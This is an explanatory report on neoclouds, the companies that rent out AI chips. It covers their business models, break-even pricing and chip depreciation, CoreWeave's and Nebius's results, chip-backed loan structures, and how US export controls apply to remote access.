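# Neoclouds: how firms that rent out AI chips make money, choose countries and fall under export controls

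## What a neocloud is

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. It buys or leases the chips, installs them in data centres, wires them into clusters and rents them to other companies, which use them over a network. Most of the chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. Neoclouds usually charge by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour, though the biggest customers reserve tens of thousands of chips for years. CoreWeave, based in New Jersey, is the largest neocloud. Its rivals include Nebius, based in Amsterdam, and the British company Nscale. Neoclouds' customers include the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Microsoft and Meta, which also run large data centres of their own.

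Analysts agree on what a typical neocloud is but disagree about which borderline firms count. The research firm Gartner uses the word for cloud providers built specifically for AI and other high-performance work, according to Gibson's *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026). Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026), a study of six leading firms, also requires a neocloud to own and operate the chips, mostly inside buildings that belong to someone else. The ownership requirement makes this definition more useful for export control, where a chip's owner, location and user can each matter separately.

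### Neighbouring businesses

Several other kinds of company handle the same chips, and some firms do more than one of these jobs.

| Business | What it owns | What it sells | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | AI chips, sometimes the building | Time on AI chips | CoreWeave, Nebius |
| Hyperscaler | Chips, data centres and a wide range of software | General cloud services, AI chips among them | Amazon, Microsoft, Google |
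| Colocation landlord | Building, power connection, cooling | Room for a customer's own machines | Equinix, Digital Realty |
| Reseller | Little, or nothing for long | Servers, or another company's chip time, for a margin | World Wide Technology |
| Marketplace | A trading platform | Access to chips that other companies own | Vast.ai |

Hyperscalers can be both competitors and customers of a neocloud, which blurs the formal distinction between the two. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* names the hyperscalers as its main competitors and says several of them are also customers. According to *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026), Microsoft alone supplied 67 percent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Bajarin describes neoclouds as outside suppliers of power and chips that hyperscalers cannot bring online fast enough themselves.

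A colocation landlord rents out only space and power, so it avoids the risk of owning chips. Bajarin estimates that CoreWeave earns $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power it runs, while Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that houses many of CoreWeave's machines, earns about $1.4 million. CoreWeave earns more because it has paid for the chips, and it bears the loss if they age faster than planned. Core Scientific is a landlord because its customer brings the hardware, though some analysts call both companies neoclouds.

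Resellers keep a small share of the price. In *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026), Chris Campbell of World Wide Technology gives the example of 1,000 Nvidia chips rented for a year at $5 an hour each. That comes to about $44 million, and a 5 percent cut would bring the reseller about $2.2 million. Marketplaces, like resellers, own no chips. *Profiling Seven Leading Neocloud Companies* (ABI Research, 2025) puts Vast.ai in a group of "asset-light" firms that rent capacity from others. It also puts the neoclouds Lambda and Crusoe in that group, which is hard to accept because ABI's own profile of Lambda mentions borrowing secured on its GPUs, and Crusoe has bought a fleet of gas turbines.

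### One chip from design to use

A site in Ward County, Texas, which Measured AI describes in detail, illustrates the supply chain. It uses Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia designs and sells its chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. A server maker such as Dell then builds the chips into racks with memory, networking and cooling. The neocloud buys the finished servers from the maker or through a reseller. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won't Survive The AI Boom*, put the terms for a comparable current server at 10 to 20 percent down and a wait of 8 to 16 weeks. Three suppliers accounted for 60 percent of CoreWeave's purchases in 2025, according to the company's filing.

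Nscale, the neocloud in Ward County, plans to install about 104,000 of these chips. A neocloud often holds its chips in a separate company set up for one project, together with the customer contract whose revenue will pay for them. Burch and Margulies explain that the neocloud manages this company day to day, but lenders can take control of it if the neocloud defaults. The legal owner may therefore have an unfamiliar name even when the operator is well known.

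Ionic Digital houses the machines. It owns the land and the electrical substation, and it mined bitcoin there until late 2025. It leases the site to an Nscale subsidiary for ten and a half years, and the subsidiary pays for construction, maintenance, insurance and taxes. Ionic has no claim on the chips and does not help run them.

Microsoft is the anchor customer, meaning that its contract pays for most of the site. Deliveries are due to start in the third quarter of 2026. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days. The end user is the company that runs its own work on the chips. This can be Microsoft or, if Microsoft resells the capacity through its cloud, a Microsoft customer that has no contract with Nscale.

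By the time a model is running, Nscale owns the chip, Ionic houses it and the end user decides what it computes. The neocloud can still cut a customer off. How much it can see of the customer's work depends on the service. Burch and Margulies report that "bare metal", a machine rented with no added software, has become the most popular way to buy. CoreWeave offers bare-metal servers, isolates each tenant's work from the others', and monitors the health of chips, network and storage. This kind of monitoring shows whether a chip is busy or failing, but not necessarily what the customer is training on it.

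In some longer chains, large neoclouds that run short of capacity rent it from smaller ones and resell it under their own name. Burch and Margulies expect this to fade once the large firms have built enough clusters, because they will have no reason to share the margin. In other chains, the operator owns neither the building nor the chips. Measured AI describes a financing vehicle that borrows about $35 billion to buy Google's AI chips and leases them directly to Anthropic, with the first gigawatt going into data centres run by the neocloud Fluidstack.

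### Why the firms arose

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a rush for Nvidia's chips, and from 2023 buyers wanted more of them than the hyperscalers could supply. A general cloud rents small amounts of computing by the hour to many customers, but an AI developer wants thousands of connected chips in one place, reserved for years and ready on a fixed date. Measured AI argues that the new firms got their opening because they were willing to commit a whole site to one tenant. One of these firms, CoreWeave, grew from 10 data centres with about 70 megawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 43 with more than 850 megawatts two years later, according to its accounts. Its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, but it lost money in all three years.

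Bitcoin miners were an unexpected source of power for neoclouds. Their machines cannot train AI models, but the miners also held land, substations and grid connections, which have become harder to get than chips. Burch and Margulies report that North American utilities quote four to seven years for a new connection. Some miners became landlords, as Ionic did. Others began renting out chips themselves: Nscale grew out of the data centres of a bitcoin miner called Arkon Energy, and Crusoe started by burning waste gas at oil wells to run computers on site. CoreWeave's three founders were former commodity traders, as Fortune (2025) noted when the company filed to sell shares.

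Power also explains why very small firms can enter. Hyperscalers look for campuses of 100 megawatts or more, so they have no interest in a waste-to-energy plant with two megawatts to spare, but that plant can power a newcomer's first cluster. Recent entrants include the shoe company Allbirds and a whiskey importer. Burch and Margulies doubt that most of them will last, and consider the chip shortage over by June 2026. Bajarin, writing two months earlier, still considered access to GPUs a bottleneck and saw power becoming another. Margulies runs a computing company, American Compute, and so has both inside knowledge of the market and a stake in it.

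Nvidia had its own reasons to help the neoclouds. Its largest customers are building substitutes for its chips, so it gains from having other customers. Google, for example, designs competing AI chips, and Anthropic has announced plans to use up to a million of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company "cultivated" the neoclouds, and it has bought shares in several of them. The motive is an inference, but it fits the fact that every GPU in CoreWeave's data centres at the end of 2025 was Nvidia's. CoreWeave, however, attributes this to its customers, whose contracts specify the brand.

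### Today's firms, by what they own

Crusoe and IREN are at the end of the range where the company owns land and power. Crusoe has procured 155 gas turbines and generators totaling about 3.8 gigawatts. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, owns both its sites and the chips in them. Ownership still varies from site to site. At Crusoe's best-known campus, in Abilene, Texas, it sold 92.3 percent of the property venture to an investment firm, and the software company Oracle supplies the chips, so Crusoe is a developer there and hardly a neocloud.

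CoreWeave and Lambda own their chips but rent the data centre space that houses them. CoreWeave has begun to develop its own data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but according to its filing for 2025, it depends on leased or licensed space. Lambda, which sold GPU hardware to researchers for years before the AI boom, put its machines into whatever colocation space it could find. Nebius is moving towards owning its sites and is building a 400-acre campus in Missouri. However, a developer owns the New Jersey building that serves Nebius's contract with Microsoft, which is worth at least $17.4 billion.

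Fluidstack owns the least property of the six firms. It operates from five leased sites in the United States, and Google has guaranteed the rent at all of them. In July 2026 it bought out its partner in the venture that built one of the five, so it is no longer purely a tenant. Measured AI's ranking of the firms by property is based largely on planned sites. None of the gigawatt-scale campuses they own will have power before 2027, and nearly all the data center space that neoclouds operate today is rented.

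The firms divide differently by how much software they offer. Bajarin groups CoreWeave and Nebius as full platforms, which add tools for scheduling, monitoring and building models, and contrasts them with IREN, which sells little beyond the machine. CoreWeave bought several software companies in 2025, including Weights & Biases, whose tools researchers use to track their experiments. Whether such tools justify a higher price is disputed. Burch and Margulies find that customers increasingly prefer bare machines; if so, those customers are choosing to bring their own tools.

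### The size of the sector

Neocloud revenue reached $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and more than $25 billion for the year, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). Those figures include some rent for buildings because they count Core Scientific. Measured AI estimates revenue of about $12 billion a quarter for mid-2026. CoreWeave accounts for a large part of that. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $3.66 billion, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026), and customers had signed contracts for a further $132.5 billion. Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during 2026, according to Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (2026).

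The sector is still a small part of cloud computing. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Synergy count that ServerNews reported in *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026). Measured AI's $12 billion would be about 7 percent of that, and the sector's share was probably somewhat higher by the autumn.

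Forecasts of neocloud revenue deserve little weight because they differ so widely. Gartner expects neoclouds to take 20 percent of a $267 billion market in 2030, or about $53 billion, which is barely above Measured AI's estimate of current annual revenue. Measured AI forecasts $300 billion for 2030. Synergy's earlier release, *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, forecast $180 billion for that year, while the growth rate in its April 2026 forecast implies nearly $250 billion. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Even when 2025 was almost over, ABI Research put that year's revenue at $42 billion, far above Synergy's figure.

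### The legal terms

US rules apply to these chips even abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS (2025) cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its main authority to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country.

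The chip rules depend on the customer's ownership as well as the destination. They treat a subsidiary according to where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. A Singapore firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing therefore counts as a Chinese-headquartered company. China is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo.

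Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it. Suppose a Japanese neocloud installs Nvidia servers in Osaka and rents them to that Singapore firm. The servers went to Japan, which is not in Country Group D:5, and they stay there, but the renter's engineers can train a model on them from any country with a good connection. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for chips in data centres that serve certain foreign customers, so licensing decisions that once depended mainly on where the hardware went and who received it now also take account of who rents it.

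## What a neocloud sells and what it must charge

Neoclouds sell time on chips in several forms, which differ in how much software is included and how long the customer commits. The simplest is the bare machine. In a managed cluster, the neocloud also replaces failed servers, looks after storage and networking, and runs the scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to free machines. Management matters most in large training runs, where one faulty chip can hold up work on thousands of others. AI developers with experienced engineers can handle such failures themselves, which helps explain why bare machines sell so well.

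Customers can rent either product by the hour or reserve it for longer. Hourly rental suits a start-up that wants to test a model or a researcher who needs eight chips for a weekend. These customers can leave at any time, so the neocloud bears the risk of idle chips and normally charges more per hour. It also has little time to find out who they are. A reservation ties the customer to a fixed number of chips for months or years and gives the neocloud a predictable income. The largest reservations are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for the reserved capacity even if it goes unused.

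### The clauses of a take-or-pay contract

The biggest contracts often last about as long as a neocloud expects its chips to work. Nebius (2025) announced a five-year agreement with Meta worth about $3 billion. OpenAI committed in March 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to a CoreWeave filing quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous collection of company records. A long contract protects the neocloud if rents fall but keeps it from charging more if they rise, as has happened to Nebius. Its deals from the second quarter of 2026 bring in $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, The Energy Mag reports, compared with about $12 million across all its 2026 capacity.

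The minimum payment is the number of reserved chips multiplied by the hourly price and the hours in the term. In the reseller's example of 1,000 chips at $5 an hour, the customer owes about $44 million a year even if half the chips sit idle, in which case it effectively pays $10 for each hour a chip is used. Some contracts have a range instead of a single total. TechInformed reports that Nebius's contract with Microsoft is worth $17.4 billion to $19.4 billion, and only the lower figure is safe to treat as committed.

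Prepayment has grown quickly. About 70 percent of Nebius's new deals in the second quarter of 2026 included prepayments, which covered an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the related capital spending. In the third quarter, more than 90 percent of the value of new contracts came with prepayments, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Nebius第三季度客户预付款覆盖相关资本开支逾100% 2027年资本开支计划达400亿至450亿美元* (2026). Those prepayments exceeded the related capital spending, but the calculation includes only contracts that met certain criteria, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). Nebius expects $10 billion of prepayments in 2026, about three times its expected revenue for the year.

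CoreWeave also relies on customer advances. It took in $2.1 billion of them in the third quarter of 2026, more than its operating cash flow, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If that cash flow includes the advances, as is usual in company accounts, the rest of the business used more cash than it produced. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Such an advance works like a loan that the neocloud repays in computing time, and the customer loses money if the neocloud fails before delivering.

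The delivery deadline matters because customers usually start paying the regular fee only when working chips are available. At $25 million a year per megawatt, a three-month delay to a 100-megawatt site delays about $625 million of revenue, while interest keeps accruing on any chips already bought. Delays are common. CoreWeave's construction fell behind in 2025 because a developer delivered buildings late, rather than because of a lack of power, according to Alpha Spread. Nebius has postponed some rented capacity, including the later stages of its New Jersey project, to the first half of 2027, and its management says the customer contracts for that capacity remain in force. A customer with a firmer deadline might have negotiated the right to cancel late batches.

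Termination clauses are meant to keep customers from avoiding the minimum payment by leaving early. A customer that leaves without cause typically owes most or all of the remaining fees, but it can leave if the neocloud fails to deliver or the service is down too often. The clause cannot protect the neocloud from a customer that runs out of money. CoreWeave warns in its filing that customers may not pay, and gives OpenAI, a private company, as an example of a customer whose credit may be riskier. If such a customer defaulted, CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else, but only at the market price at that time. Lenders face the same risk when they accept these contracts as security for loans.

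### The break-even price of a GPU-hour

A neocloud has to recover the cost of a chip, with interest, before the chip stops earning. Suppose the chip costs P, the interest rate is r and the chip earns for n years. Equal yearly payments of A are worth A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)^2 + … + A/(1+r)^n today, which simplifies to A × (1−(1+r)^−n)/r. Setting this equal to P and solving for A gives the yearly capital cost:

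A = P × r/(1−(1+r)^−n)

This is the formula for a fixed-rate mortgage. The neocloud also has a yearly running cost, C. A year has 8,760 hours, and the neocloud sells a share u of them, so the break-even price is:

price per GPU-hour = (A + C)/(8,760 × u)

Neoclouds rarely publish what they pay for a server, but Nebius's third-quarter results allow an estimate. ServerNews reports that Nebius's newest contracts bring in more than $25 million a year per megawatt, and that revenue from comparable contracts of one to three years repays the investment in 19 months. A megawatt of new capacity therefore costs roughly $40 million, or 19 months of revenue, though the revenue and payback figures may cover slightly different contracts. If a current Nvidia chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, a megawatt supports 500 chips, which works out to $80,000 per chip or $640,000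 per eight-chip server. This installed cost probably includes networking, storage and some site work as well as the server.

Rent is about $1.4 million a year per megawatt, based on Bajarin's estimate of what Core Scientific earns as a landlord. Electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.6 million, and the example allows $1 million for staff, repairs and insurance. Running costs therefore total $3 million a year per megawatt, or $6,000 a chip. Dina reports that CoreWeave expects to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a planned loan tied to customer contracts, about half the yield on its junk bonds, so 10 percent is a reasonable middle rate. The example uses a five-year life for the chips, as Nebius does, and assumes that the neocloud sells 90 percent of their hours.

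The yearly capital cost is then $80,000 × 0.2638, or about $21,100. Adding $6,000 brings the total to $27,100, which the neocloud has to recover over 7,884 hours, so the break-even price is $3.44 an hour. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Break-even price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| None (5 years, 10 percent interest, 90 percent sold) | $3.44 |
| Life of 6 years | $3.09 |
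| Life of 4 years | $3.96 |
| Life of 3 years | $4.84 |
| Interest rate of 7 percent | $3.24 |
| Interest rate of 14 percent | $3.72 |
| 100 percent of hours sold | $3.09 |
| 60 percent of hours sold | $5.16 |

Although neoclouds borrow heavily, the interest rate affects their break-even price less than the hardware's life or the share of hours sold. Doubling the rate from 7 to 14 percent raises the break-even price by about 15 percent, whereas shortening the hardware's life from five years to three raises it by 41 percent, and selling 60 percent of the hours instead of 90 raises it by half. A take-or-pay contract is valuable mainly because it fixes the share of hours sold, but it can also lower the interest rate. If a customer paid the full $80,000 in advance and charged no interest, the break-even price would fall to $2.79.

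Nebius's newest contracts are well above these prices. At $25 million per megawatt a year and 500 chips per megawatt, the customer pays about $5.71 per chip per hour. Nebius's older average of $12 million works out at $2.74. That would not cover the cost of new equipment, which requires about $13.6 million per megawatt a year even with every hour sold. Nebius presumably paid less for the equipment behind many of those older contracts. The number of chips per megawatt does not affect this comparison, because it changes the price and the cost per chip in the same proportion.

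The length of the contract determines how much risk remains. A three-year contract at $5.71 an hour would repay the whole investment with interest even if the chips were worthless afterwards, since the break-even price for three fully sold years is $4.36. After a one-year contract, the neocloud would still have about $44,000 per chip to recover. It would need to charge about $2.50 an hour for four more years and sell 90 percent of the hours, and chips of that age may not rent for that much.

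### How fast chips lose value

Companies estimate this themselves when they set a depreciation period, the number of years over which they spread an asset's cost in their accounts. CoreWeave uses six years for its servers and Nebius uses five. Among larger companies, in 2025 Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. For an $80,000 chip, the annual expense is about $13,300 over six years, $16,000 over five and $26,700 over three. A shorter period can turn a reported profit into a loss, though it doesn't change how much cash the company has.

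Nebius's latest quarter shows how easily a shorter assumed equipment life can turn a profit into a loss. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before depreciation, interest and tax, was $465.8 million. Its operating profit, which is calculated after depreciation, was $50.4 million. Some of the difference will be other costs, such as shares given to staff. But if $300 million of it was depreciation on equipment assumed to last five years, assuming four years instead would have added $75 million of expense and produced an operating loss.

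Critics of long depreciation periods point to Nvidia's release schedule. Its Ampere chips came out in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024, and CoreWeave signed its first contracts for the next generation, Vera Rubin, in early 2026. Each generation does more work for the same electricity, so customers should pay less over time for an hour on an old one. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that a product cycle of two to three years does not justify longer depreciation periods, and estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

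CoreWeave argues that customers still pay for old chips. In the first quarter of 2026 it was earning money from Ampere chips as well as the newer Hopper and Blackwell, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. In August its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, Fortune (2026) reports. A company can train a model on the latest chips and use older ones to run smaller experiments or answer its users' questions.

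This is good evidence that chips can work and find customers for close to six years, and against the idea that they become worthless in two or three. It is weaker evidence about how much they will earn. Intrator has an obvious interest in chips having a long life, and was describing a period of scarce supply. Rental prices fell in November 2026. An Ampere chip that still earns something may earn far less than CoreWeave assumed in its depreciation schedule when it bought the chip.

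Although a shortage of chips lengthens their useful life, a shortage of power can shorten it, because old chips use electricity that could run new ones. In the worked example, old chips that bring in $12 million a year per megawatt leave $9 million after running costs. New chips that bring in $25 million leave about $11.4 million after running costs, hardware and interest. A neocloud with a fixed supply of electricity would therefore do better to replace the old chips once their contracts ended, even if they still worked and had customers. Old chips would have to bring in about $14.4 million a year per megawatt to be worth keeping.

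Five years therefore looks like a fair estimate for chips with long contracts, and six looks optimistic for chips that a neocloud must rent out again after a year or two. The best test will come when many Hopper and Blackwell chips reach the end of their first contracts.

### CoreWeave's and Nebius's results

CoreWeave and Nebius both made an operating profit in the quarter to September 2026 but a net loss after interest and other costs. CoreWeave's figures below come from its results as Dina reports them. Nebius's revenue and backlog come from ServerNews, and its operating profit and interest come from another Chinese financial site, 金融界, in *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期、明年资本开支指引超400亿美元，难缓AI支出融资担忧* (2026). The customer shares come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

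| July to September 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | $980.8 million |
| Growth over a year | 168 percent | 571 percent |
| Operating profit | $207 million | $50.4 million |
| Interest expense | $846 million | $112.5 million |
| Net loss | $709 million | $37.5 million |
| Backlog at end of September | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 30 percent | 33 percent |

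Interest took 23 percent of CoreWeave's revenue and 11 percent of Nebius's. CoreWeave reported an operating loss of $49 million for the second quarter, which was $256 million better than its result three months earlier, but interest rose by $206 million over the same period and used up most of the gain. One analyst whom Dina quotes calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". That judgement may be too harsh, since CoreWeave's revenue is growing fast and it pays interest on equipment that has yet to earn anything. It will be easier to defend if the losses continue once construction slows.

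Nebius's small loss included a one-off cost of $49.5 million for persuading holders of convertible bonds to exchange them for shares. Interest and that cost together exceeded the operating profit by about $112 million, so other income or tax credits must have offset about $74 million of the gap. The company expects to break even before tax in the last quarter of 2027, assuming its computing equipment lasts five years. It plans to be far larger by then, with revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion for 2027 and capital spending of $40 billion to $45 billion.

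The backlog is the money customers have agreed to pay for future services. CoreWeave's rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months and equals about nine years of revenue at the latest quarterly rate. Much of it depends on data centres that CoreWeave has yet to finish, and the company plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and construction in 2026 alone. Nebius's backlog grew by only $1.2 billion in the quarter, although customers have signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of July. Revenue already earned accounts for about $1 billion of the difference. Nebius probably either signed most of the rest after September or cannot yet count it under accounting rules.

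CoreWeave depends much less on its largest customer than it used to. Microsoft provided 67 percent of its revenue in 2025, more than double the largest customer's share in the latest quarter. CoreWeave's backlog became less concentrated before its revenue did. According to Alpha Spread, one customer accounted for 85 percent of the backlog at the start of 2025, but by the autumn none accounted for more than 35 percent. CoreWeave has since added Anthropic as a customer and signed a $21 billion agreement with Meta. Nebius's recent customers include the AI developers Reflection and Cohere and a quantitative-trading firm. Smaller neoclouds can be more exposed. The Japanese company Datasection, for example, depends on one customer.

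A third of revenue from one buyer is still a lot for companies with such large fixed costs. *Counterparty Concentration and Depreciation Define CoreWeave Now* (Sirois, 2026) treats reliance on a few customers and the fall in chip values as CoreWeave's two defining problems, and each makes the other worse. If a large customer left, CoreWeave would have to rent out tens of thousands of used chips at once, which could push their price down. Sean points out that the companies identify their largest customers only by letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge how likely such a departure is.

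### Why hyperscalers rent from smaller rivals

On cost alone, a hyperscaler should prefer to own its chips. If it could borrow at 5 percent and keep every chip busy, it would break even in the worked example at about $2.80 an hour, roughly half of what Nebius charges under its newest contracts. Hyperscalers may well pay Nebius less than the newest contract prices, because Microsoft signed in 2025, before prices rose, and some of the recent buyers are AI developers and a trading firm. But what hyperscalers pay still has to cover the neocloud's higher cost of borrowing and leave it a profit.

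Speed is the most convincing reason to pay the difference. When Nebius signed its contract with Meta in November 2025, it planned to install the necessary capacity within three months, and it told shareholders that the contract would have been larger if it had had more capacity. Meta is not a general cloud company, but it builds data centres on a similar scale and could have bought the chips itself, though it could not have had a new site with a grid connection in three months. Microsoft has a further reason to hurry, since customers it turns away may go to Amazon or Google. By renting capacity from a neocloud and reselling it, Microsoft keeps the customer and part of the revenue.

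Renting also limits how long a hyperscaler is exposed to falling chip values. If a better chip appears in the third year of a three-year contract, the hyperscaler can leave when the contract ends, and the owner bears the loss on a chip bought for $80,000. A five-year contract gives less protection because it covers most of the chip's likely life.

Speed and flexibility explain hyperscalers' contracts with neoclouds better than saving cash or accounting does. If demand weakens, a hyperscaler can keep its own chips busy and let its rental contracts expire, leaving the neocloud to find new customers for the used ones. Saving cash was a more plausible motive when the neocloud borrowed the money and the hyperscaler paid monthly. A customer that prepays the full cost of the chips spends about as much cash as if it had bought them, and does not own them at the end. Some hyperscalers may still prefer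 rent to ownership because of how each appears in their accounts.

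## How neoclouds borrow to buy chips

A neocloud has to borrow much of the cost of its chips unless its customers prepay for everything. CoreWeave pays very high rates when it borrows on its own credit, so it also uses loans secured on chips and on a customer's promise to rent them. Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) shows that CoreWeave's loans of this kind have grown from $2.3 billion in 2023 to single facilities several times that size.

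### A $3.1 billion loan, step by step

In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion, due on 15 November 2031. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the interest rate is 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark US rate. If SOFR is about 3.65 percent, CoreWeave would pay about 8.15 percent, or roughly $250 million a year if it borrowed the full amount.

To borrow money for chips, a neocloud first needs customers. CoreWeave's new $3.1 billion loan depends on contracts with two large companies whose credit ratings are below investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. Investment grade means a rating of at least BBB- or Baa3, and many insurers and pension funds buy little debt rated below that. The published contract doesn't name the customers.

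As is usual, CoreWeave then put the chips and the customer contracts into a separate company, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC. This company is the borrower and pays CoreWeave a management fee. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the lenders have first claim on nearly everything the borrower owns and on the shares in it. If the borrower defaults, they can take over a working business with its contracts in place, ahead of CoreWeave's other creditors.

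The lenders advance money as equipment arrives. They cover 71.42 percent of the spending on it, plus fees, so on $100 million of servers they lend about $71 million and CoreWeave pays the other $29 million. As a condition of funding, the agreement requires the borrower to own the equipment, have it delivered to or near the data centre, and have power and insurance in place. CoreWeave had until 30 September 2026 to draw the money.

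Customers pay into an account that the lenders can take control of. That money first covers rent, electricity and other running costs, because the data centre can't earn anything without power. It then pays the lenders' interest and principal, and after that fills a reserve that must hold three months of interest and one month of principal. CoreWeave's management fee comes next, and CoreWeave can take what is left only if the borrower is up to date. If a serious breach gives either side the right to end a customer contract, any cash left after the debt payments and the reserve goes into a locked account.

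The borrower's income after running costs must also be at least 1.35 times its debt payments. In the previous section's example, each megawatt needs $40 million of equipment and costs $3 million a year to run. A loan for 71.42 percent of the equipment cost, repaid in equal instalments over five years at 8.15 percent, would require payments of about $7.2 million a year per megawatt. After running costs, income from Nebius's newest contracts, at $25 million a year per megawatt, would cover those payments about three times. Its older average of $12 million would cover them only 1.25 times, which would break the condition. CoreWeave could repair a breach by putting in its own cash, if it had enough.

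### How lenders set the rate

CoreWeave closed four chip-backed loans in 2026, and the differences between them show what lenders charge for. In the table, the March terms come from CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the August terms from CoreWeave (2026) and the December terms from 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The share of equipment cost in the other three loans comes from Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (2026) and the May agreement.

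| Loan in 2026 | Size | Points above benchmark | Customers | Share of equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | 2.25 | Meta | 90 percent |
| May | $3.1 billion | 4.5 | Two companies below investment grade | 71 percent |
| August | $2.6 billion | 5.5 | A mix, on contracts averaging three years | 70 percent |
| December | $4.35 billion | 3 | Meta | Over 90 percent planned |

The customer's credit matters most. Moody's rated the March loan A3, well inside investment grade (Latham & Watkins, 2026), although CoreWeave itself has a junk rating. The fixed-rate part of the loan cost about 5.9 percent when Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5 percent. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, attribute the 0.9-point gap to CoreWeave's execution risk, the chance that it fails to deliver what Meta has ordered.

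That price has since risen. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in November Meta's new five-year notes paid 5.85 percent, while CoreWeave expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on its next Meta-backed loan, a gap of 1.15 to 1.65 percentage points. CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent at the time. Lenders evidently still thought CoreWeave much less likely than Meta to repay, and they wanted extra interest for lending to CoreWeave even when Meta backed the loan.

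Lenders also compare the length of the customer contracts with the length of the loan. The August loan lasts about five years and its customer contracts about three, so CoreWeave will have to rent out the chips again before it has repaid the debt. Suppose the lenders advanced $56,000 on an $80,000 chip, at 9.15 percent and repaid in equal yearly instalments. After three years the neocloud would still owe about $25,000, and it would need to rent out the chip for roughly $2.60 an hour over the last two years, with 90 percent of the hours sold. The loan is a sign of lenders' confidence in older chips, as CoreWeave says, but they charged a full percentage point more than in May for taking the risk.

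The chips' resale value matters mainly in such cases. Clifford Chance finds that lenders increasingly base loan sizes on contracted revenue rather than on what the chips might sell for. It puts a GPU's economic life at three to five years, while CoreWeave's May agreement spreads depreciation over six. Nishball and colleagues add that most rental deals are private and that lenders have no active derivatives market from which to estimate the future price of a used chip.

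Their July 2026 article makes the stronger claim that neoclouds can find almost no lenders without a five-year contract backed by a hyperscaler. CoreWeave's May and August loans suggest a somewhat wider market, at least for the largest neocloud, but the claim is probably fair for smaller firms. Interest rates also affect smaller firms' profits. In the article's model, a rise in borrowing costs from 5.62 to 10 percent cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent.

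### Convertible notes and other company debt

Chip-backed loans accounted for only part of CoreWeave's new borrowing in 2026. Its debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months, of which about $8 billion was in the separate companies that hold individual deals, Cape Fear Advisors calculates. The rest was borrowing by the parent company or credit linked to equipment purchases. The parent borrows because it must cover part of the equipment cost of each deal and pay overheads and interest on older debt.

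The parent borrows partly through convertible notes, which are bonds that the holder can exchange for shares on agreed terms. CoreWeave had $4.2 billion of new convertible notes, due in 2033, on its books by the end of September. Investors accept a lower interest rate on these notes because they gain if the share price rises far enough. Conversion dilutes existing shareholders, since the company issues new shares and each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. If the share price stays low, the company has to repay the notes in cash.

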